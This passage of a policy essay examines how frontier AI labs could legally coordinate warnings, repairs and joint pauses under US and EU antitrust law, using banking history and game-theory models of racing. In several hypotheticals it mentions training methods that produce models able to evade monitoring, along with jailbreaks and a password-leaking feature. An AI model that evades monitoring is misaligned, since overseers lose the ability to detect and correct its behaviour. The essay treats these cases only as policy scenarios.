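The supervision in section 708 would transfer well to AI. The Pujo committee objected to bankers judging their rivals in private, whereas section 708 lets an official attend meetings, read the records and end the arrangement. The requirement for separate plans of action is also useful, because labs could have one plan for sharing repairs and a stricter one for pausing.

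The five-month wait would not work in an AI emergency, so labs would need to agree on the text and get it approved in advance, leaving an official only to confirm that the conditions for using it had been met. American shipping companies offer a precedent. They have a standing agreement under section 708 to provide vessels in a military emergency, and the government can activate it in stages.

Participants could draft the agreement in public meetings, but discussing a jailbreak there while it still works would be dangerous. The government would also need people who understand frontier models and can join a call at any hour. Without them, it would face a worse version of FEMA's staffing problem.

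Another difficulty is whether an AI incident counts as national defence. The act's definition includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so it would probably cover a model that was attacking hospitals or power stations. It is less clear whether it would cover a training method that produces models able to evade monitoring, if nothing has yet gone wrong outside the lab.

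A bill to renew the act until 2031 would extend the definition to public health emergencies but not to AI incidents. It would also set up a subcommittee to study technologies including AI. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate companion by mid-August.

The Attorney General's finding might be the biggest obstacle. The pandemic agreement was meant to increase supply, but a joint pause would reduce it. An Attorney General could reasonably ask why a warning would not be enough, and the labs would need a specific answer, such as the risk that a warning would alert attackers.

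Section 708 also provides a defence against breach-of-contract claims when an approved emergency action mainly caused the breach. The banks had nothing similar when they stopped paying depositors. A lab that withdrew a feature its business customers had paid for might need this defence as much as the antitrust one.

Even a well-prepared agreement would bind only the labs that signed it. To stop an unwilling developer, the government would need the legal power to order it to stop, and labs would need no antitrust exemption to obey such an order. But an official with this power could stop useful work by mistake, and a lab might challenge the order in court. Congress does not seem to have created such a power for frontier models, and in November Amodei was still proposing legislation to limit the pace of their development.

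### Is a new exemption worth the risk?

Felstead wants narrow protection rather than a general exemption, and makes two main proposals to Congress.

The first would amend the NCRPA to allow some restrictions on output. The labs would have to show that a restriction reduced a specific risk, such as a newly discovered vulnerability, and agree on it through a transparent process with a time limit and a way to review it.

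The second is an exemption modelled on the 2015 cybersecurity law. Felstead supports a May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute that would protect the exchange of "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk". The antitrust agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would cover biological and other dangers that the cybersecurity law probably misses.

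Miller and some critics of the September waiver request counter that existing law is already flexible enough. Felstead himself expects most joint safety work to survive a lawsuit, and he offers little evidence that antitrust fears have stopped any particular project.

Exemptions can also invite collusion. Abbott, who favours more cooperation, would withdraw protection if companies used safety as a pretext for a cartel. The draft exemption's wording leaves some room for such a pretext. Labs that believe racing is a frontier model risk could exchange launch dates and describe them as information that helps reduce that risk. The agencies could seek an injunction only if they found out, and an injunction would not compensate customers for earlier losses.

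The critics are mostly right about routine testing and software patches, where another exemption would add little. Felstead has the better case on urgent warnings about dangers outside cybersecurity, because a lawyer's hesitation could delay them and a narrow exemption would do very little harm to competition. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by copying the 2015 law's ban on sharing future competitive plans.

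A joint pause deserves more caution. The proposed amendment to the NCRPA would require a reviewable process but doesn't specify who would conduct the review. If the labs reviewed themselves, they would decide when the danger began and when competition could resume. A supervised agreement would take longer to prepare, but it would put someone other than the competitors in charge.

### What an American waiver would leave open abroad

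EU competition law applies to agreements that affect the European market, even if American companies make them in California. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Since 2004, companies have had to assess for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for the exception in Article 101(3), and to prove it if someone challenges them. The agreement must meet four conditions:

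- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
- every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit;
- the companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

A 72-hour withdrawal of one flawed feature might well pass. Customers would benefit from the repair, and the labs would still compete in everything else. The third condition would be the hardest to meet, because the labs would have to show that separate decisions could not have worked. An open-ended halt to frontier training would probably fail the fourth condition, because the labs would stop competing on their most important future products.

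The EU also exempts some categories of joint research automatically. For competitors, the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and it does not protect agreements to limit output. The European Commission can give informal guidance on unusual cases. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to makers of generic medicines who wanted to coordinate supplies for COVID-19 patients. Labs could ask for a similar letter, but it would not bind national courts.

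An American waiver would therefore leave the labs open to investigations and customer claims in the EU and Britain, which have separate competition laws. A lab can switch off a feature in one region only, but it can't limit a pause in a training run to the US. The labs would have to show European officials the plan before an emergency and adjust it to satisfy both sets of rules.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a provider that refuses. This power could make an agreement between labs unnecessary, but stopping sales in Europe would not necessarily stop the training of the next model elsewhere.

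### A minimum set of terms

The following terms would be enough for an emergency scheme. The suggested time limits are based partly on how long the labs took to respond in 2026.

1. Labs may send each other technical warnings and repairs immediately, without approval, for any serious model danger.
2. A joint pause requires a specific flaw, training method or failed test. A designated official must confirm the danger in writing, and general concern about the race is not enough.
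3. An official attends every discussion of the pause and can end the discussion or the pause.
4. The labs record these discussions. Antitrust officials can read the records at once, and the public gets a summary when the details are no longer dangerous.
5. Nobody discusses prices, customers, launch dates or unrelated research.
6. The pause ends after 72 hours. The official may extend it on fresh evidence, up to a total of 30 days.
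7. Any lab may restart early if its own repair passes an independent test. Any developer with the same problem may join the scheme and receive the shared repair.
8. Labs that keep to the terms have a defence against federal, state and private antitrust claims, but not against claims for harm that their models caused.
9. The whole scheme expires after three years unless officials renew it.

The 30-day limit is long enough for a case like OpenAI's, where the company took ten days from the alert to find every running copy of the models involved. It is far too short for the one- or two-year slowdown that Amodei wanted. Labs that wanted to stop for longer would have to persuade Congress, which is the right place to debate the pace of a whole industry.

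Most of these terms could go into an agreement under section 708, if the Attorney General made the necessary findings. The first term would need a new law to cover dangers outside cybersecurity, and its cybersecurity part depends on Congress renewing the 2015 act.

Under these terms, labs could deal with the password-leaking feature in a morning. Suppose lab A discovers the flaw at 9 a.m. on a Monday and sends the technical details to its two rivals by 10. The three labs join a call at 11 with the official on duty, who confirms the danger, and they all switch off the feature at noon. If the official doesn't answer, each lab can still switch it off alone, as the law already allows. The pause ends at noon on Thursday unless the official sees a reason to continue it.

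## Do AI labs have the incentives that made bankers help each other?

AI labs have some of the incentives that made bankers help each other, but in a weaker form. A New York bank could lose money within hours when a rival failed, and it earned interest when it helped. A lab might lose very little from a rival's disaster, and might even gain customers. Self-interest therefore gives labs a fairly good reason to send warnings that take little effort, less reason to give away fixes, and rarely any reason to pause alone.

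### When a lab would act

A lab that cares only about its own profits will take a safety measure if:

reduction in the chance of harm × harm to the lab itself > direct cost + advantage lost to rivals

- **Reduction in the chance of harm** is in percentage points. If a pause lowers the chance of a serious incident from 8% to 3%, the reduction is 5 points.
- **Harm to the lab itself** includes lost customers, repairs, fines and damages. It leaves out whatever the victims suffer without compensation.
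- **Direct cost** is what the lab would pay even if it had no competitors, such as the cost of idle computers and late sales.
- **Advantage lost to rivals** is the business and the technical lead that competitors gain because the lab acted and they didn't.

Real companies have motives besides profit. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, also mostly treat AI companies as pure profit-seekers, but only to study a kind of worst case. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they thought people in such companies cared about the effects of their products. The chance of an incident is also very hard to estimate to within a few percentage points, so the condition is more useful for comparing incentives than for making decisions.

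### A pause worth $500 million

Suppose labs A and B are each other's only serious competitor, and both use a training method that has started to produce models that evade monitoring. (All figures are invented.) A pause would cut a lab's chance of a serious incident with its own model by 5 percentage points. The incident would cost the lab $10 billion, so the pause is worth $500 million to it. The direct cost of the pause is $200 million.

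If A pauses alone, it also loses $500 million to B, which raises the cost of pausing from $200 million to $700 million. The benefit to A is only $500 million, so it keeps training. If both labs pause, neither loses money to the other, so each gains $500 million at a cost of $200 million and comes out $300 million ahead.

Even then, each lab is tempted to resume first. If A secretly restarts while B stays idle, A loses the $500 million of extra safety but avoids the $200 million cost and takes $500 million of business from B. It ends up $500 million ahead instead of $300 million. B has the same incentive, so both labs may resume training even though both would prefer the joint pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied to the real labs in July 2026.

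*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from a game in which an unsafe choice earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. It earns 2.4 points rather than 1 against a safe rival, and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. But unsafe choices also build up a risk of losing the winnings. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss, so the unsafe pair does worse once the risk passes about 13%. As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. Unlike the players, a company has lawyers and safety staff to restrain it, but the result suggests that a joint pause is most fragile when one lab believes it is falling behind.

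Public appeals have done little to change these incentives. Felstead recalls that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead blames the labs' lack of confidence in each other, though some may have disagreed with the letter.

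### Harm to everybody else

If we add $90 billion of harm to outsiders, such as hospitals that lose their computer systems, A's pause would prevent $5 billion of expected harm in total, for a direct cost of $200 million. B gains the $500 million that A loses to it, so that money isn't a loss to society as a whole. The public would want A to pause even if B carried on, but the harm to outsiders doesn't change A's own calculation.

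A would pause alone if it expected to bear more than $14 billion of the harm. Liability could therefore be enough to make A pause even if courts made it pay for only a little over $4 billion of the outsiders' losses, or less than 5%. But Askell and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more than it has. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a lab, the lab loses no more from one ten times larger.

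Greater liability would also make labs more reluctant to send warnings that could become evidence against them, unless Congress protected the warnings from use in lawsuits.

A warning is much easier to justify than a pause. Suppose lab A discovers a jailbreak that also works on lab B's model. Telling B takes $50,000 of staff time and saves B $1 million of research. A disaster at B would cost A $500 million, because customers would become nervous and the government would impose new rules on both labs. If the warning cuts the chance of that disaster by just 1 percentage point, it is worth $5 million to A, so A should send it even if B promises nothing in return.

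That conclusion depends on B's disaster being bad for A. If B's customers would move to A and bring in more than $500 million, A would profit by staying silent. A might also stay silent if its lawyers thought the warning would add $10 million to its expected legal costs.

### Trust and verification

Askell and colleagues list five things that make companies more likely to cooperate: trust that the other company will cooperate, a large benefit when everyone cooperates, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain for a company that exploits another's cooperation, and a large loss for everyone if nobody cooperates.

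Trust alone would not be enough to make the labs pause. If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will pause, then pausing is worth 300*p* − 200(1 − *p*) million dollars to A, and continuing is worth 500*p* million. Continuing is therefore worth $200 million more for any value of *p*, so A would earn more by breaking its promise to pause even if it were certain that B would pause.

Verification makes a head start less valuable. Suppose outside evaluators work in both labs and can report a restart within days, so the other lab restarts too. The head start is then worth only $100 million. The table shows A's gain or loss compared with no pause, ignoring the small cost of a pause that ends after a few days.

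| | Nobody detects a restart | Evaluators report a restart within days |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | +$300 million | +$300 million |
| A trains while B pauses | +$500 million | +$100 million |
| A pauses while B trains | −$200 million | −$100 million |
| Both labs train | 0 | 0 |

With evaluators in place, A does better by pausing if it thinks the chance that B will also pause is more than one in three. Trust now matters because A no longer does better by cheating when B pauses.

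Askell and colleagues suggest that labs can build that trust by opening up a little at a time, so that none has much to lose at any stage. They also warn that distrust can reinforce itself in the same way, and that cooperation is harder when the leading labs are close together, because a short head start can then decide who leads.

Labs may also overestimate what a head start is worth. Askell and colleagues note that the second company into a market can often copy the first and avoid its mistakes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic has talked of a potential market of $30 trillion. A lab that believes such figures would value a lost lead at far more than $500 million.

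### How dangerous must the race be?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), while safety knowledge improves at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

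A company's profits grow at a rate α as its own technology improves, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's improves. When both race, their progress partly cancels out, so profits grow at only α − β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race as a single "effective hazard" and find three possibilities:

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a permanent slowdown together.
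- If it is between that level and (1 − *g*)α, they can settle into either racing or "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last but a permanent race can't.

In the middle range, the same two companies could end up racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is 0.9. By its formulas, two companies that start level with safety earn 0.40 each if they pace forever and about 0.345 if they race, measured against their initial profits, so pacing is worth about 16% more. But a company with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing.

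Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a company can hide its new models for six months, it can race for that long before its rival responds. With *g* at one half, it would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the middle range, when the hazard also has a low enough ceiling, the companies can keep pacing only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR, working inside the labs, could shorten the delay.

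The model probably makes cooperation look easier than it is. In the model, the disaster ruins both companies, so neither can profit from the other's misfortune, and no third company can overtake them. The companies can sustain a slowdown by each threatening to race forever if the other cheats. This threat is less believable in an emergency, because a lab that stopped using a dangerous training method would be threatening to start using it again. However, the companies in the model ignore harm to the public, and Fudenberg and Koh note that slowing down would be easier to sustain if they took it into account.

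### Banks and labs compared

| | New York banks before 1914 | Frontier labs in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily dealings | Members owed each other money every day | Some buy computing power or sell each other's models, but they settle no common account |
| Mutual exposure | A failure could cause losses and runs elsewhere within hours | Labs share flaws, regulators and investors, but customers can switch |
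| Inspection | A committee of rivals could read a member's books | Outside evaluators have begun work at some labs |
| Penalties | Expulsion could close a bank | Expulsion from a sharing group would leave a lab in business |
| Outsiders | Mainly trust companies in the same city | Foreign and open-weight developers, many beyond the reach of American law |
| Reversing the harm | Banks could often repay money later | Nobody can reverse deaths or recall stolen weights |

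The most important difference between the banks and AI labs is probably that the banks dealt with each other every day. A bank that accepted a loan certificate was protecting itself from the failure of a rival that owed it money. Hoag cites a suggestion that banks lent to their rivals to stop a panic from spreading. This incentive also helps to explain why, in 1907, New York's national banks gained deposits while the trust companies outside the clearing house lost them.

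Even among clearing house members, most did not expand their lending in a panic. By Hoag's figures, 11 of New York's 64 member banks increased their loans between December 1892 and the autumn of 1893, by about 7% in total. The other 53 cut theirs by about 13%. Some of those banks may have been too short of cash to do anything else, so the cuts don't prove they were selfish. Hoag also suggests that careful banks might cooperate less if risky ones kept needing help. A lab with good safeguards could likewise become less willing to help a careless rival.

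Investors could give labs something closer to the banks' mutual exposure. Axios reported that about 40% of the stock market depended on the story investors told about AI. If a disaster at one lab led them to sell shares in all AI companies, its rivals would also suffer within hours. Government policy could have a similar effect. If labs expected governments to respond to a catastrophe at one lab by halting frontier training at all of them, each would have a large stake in the others' safety, though careful labs would have to stop training because of a careless one's mistake.

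A lack of penalties is easier to fix, because a regulator can impose them. Askell and colleagues describe the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect plants and share good practice. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. One possible reason is that the institute has an agreement with the federal regulator, which can punish companies.

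Bankers also expected to meet again the next morning, and a bank that cheated in one panic could need help in the next. Askell and colleagues argue that repeated dealings make cooperation easier, but that very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a one-time interaction. If one lab expects to be far ahead within a year, its rivals' future goodwill matters less to it. Penalties are also weaker when the harm is irreversible, because a fine can't undo the damage.

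### Developers outside the agreement

A pause by A and B doesn't stop anybody else. If a foreign lab would take $150 million of A's business during the joint pause, A's gain falls from $300 million to $150 million. If outsiders would take more than $300 million, A would do better with no pause at all. A would probably lose far less than $300 million to outsiders in a 72-hour stop, but it might not in a slowdown of a year or two.

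According to Axios, American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China, where open-weight models are catching up. Felstead notes that Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause include that leading labs in several countries stop and that each can verify the others have done so.

Governments face a similar choice about whether to restrain their own developers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. The variables are the capability gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology and the uncertainty about how it will develop.

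*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more optimistic. It gives each country 5 points if neither races. If only one races, that country gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by holding back, as long as it expects the other to do the same. But this result depends on the assumption that even the winner of a race faces serious danger. A government that expected to win safely would value racing alone at more than 5, and would again face the prisoner's dilemma.

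An open-weight developer can stop training its next model, but it can't switch off a feature in copies people have already downloaded. Warnings and filters can still help those people, so labs should share them with open-weight developers even when those developers can't join a pause. Open-weight developers may also be able to help in return. Hugging Face, for example, used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate the July break-in.

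### Why cash moves more easily than a fix

A bank that received $800,000 in cash did not have to test it first, because a dollar was equally usable at every bank. The borrower could repay the money later, and until then the lender could charge interest and hold securities as collateral.

A safety fix has few of these advantages. It may not work on another lab's model, and the recipient can't give back what it has learned. The labs would also find it hard to agree on a price, because B can't judge A's fix without seeing how it works, and once B has seen it, B may no longer need to pay. Askell and colleagues add that code, data and research results are hard to separate from a company's product plans and private infrastructure. A's engineers would have to separate them during an emergency, when they were already busy.

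A lab that shares a fix can keep using it, but loses some of its reputation for having the safer product. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to make safety something on which AI companies compete. This competition gives labs a good reason to invent safeguards, but it also means they lose more of their advantage by sharing the best ones.

### When secrecy helps and when it harms

*The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking* (Gorton, 2013) argues that private bank money works best when outsiders can't easily learn about a bank's condition. If the price of a bank's deposits moved with every rumour, a dollar in one bank would no longer be worth a dollar in another, and shopkeepers would have to investigate a customer's bank before accepting a cheque. In Gorton's view, this necessary secrecy is why banks need regulators and examiners.

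The argument for keeping bad news quiet doesn't apply to AI incidents. Bad news can start a run that ruins a sound bank, but if a hospital learns that its AI assistant can leak passwords, it can reduce the harm by switching off the assistant and changing the passwords. A lab that keeps quiet to avoid alarm protects its own reputation and leaves the hospital exposed.

Labs still have to keep the details of a flaw from attackers until a repair is ready, but a hospital can switch off a feature without knowing how the attack works. A lab also has a selfish reason to keep the details secret for too long, so an outside evaluator or an official should decide when to publish them.
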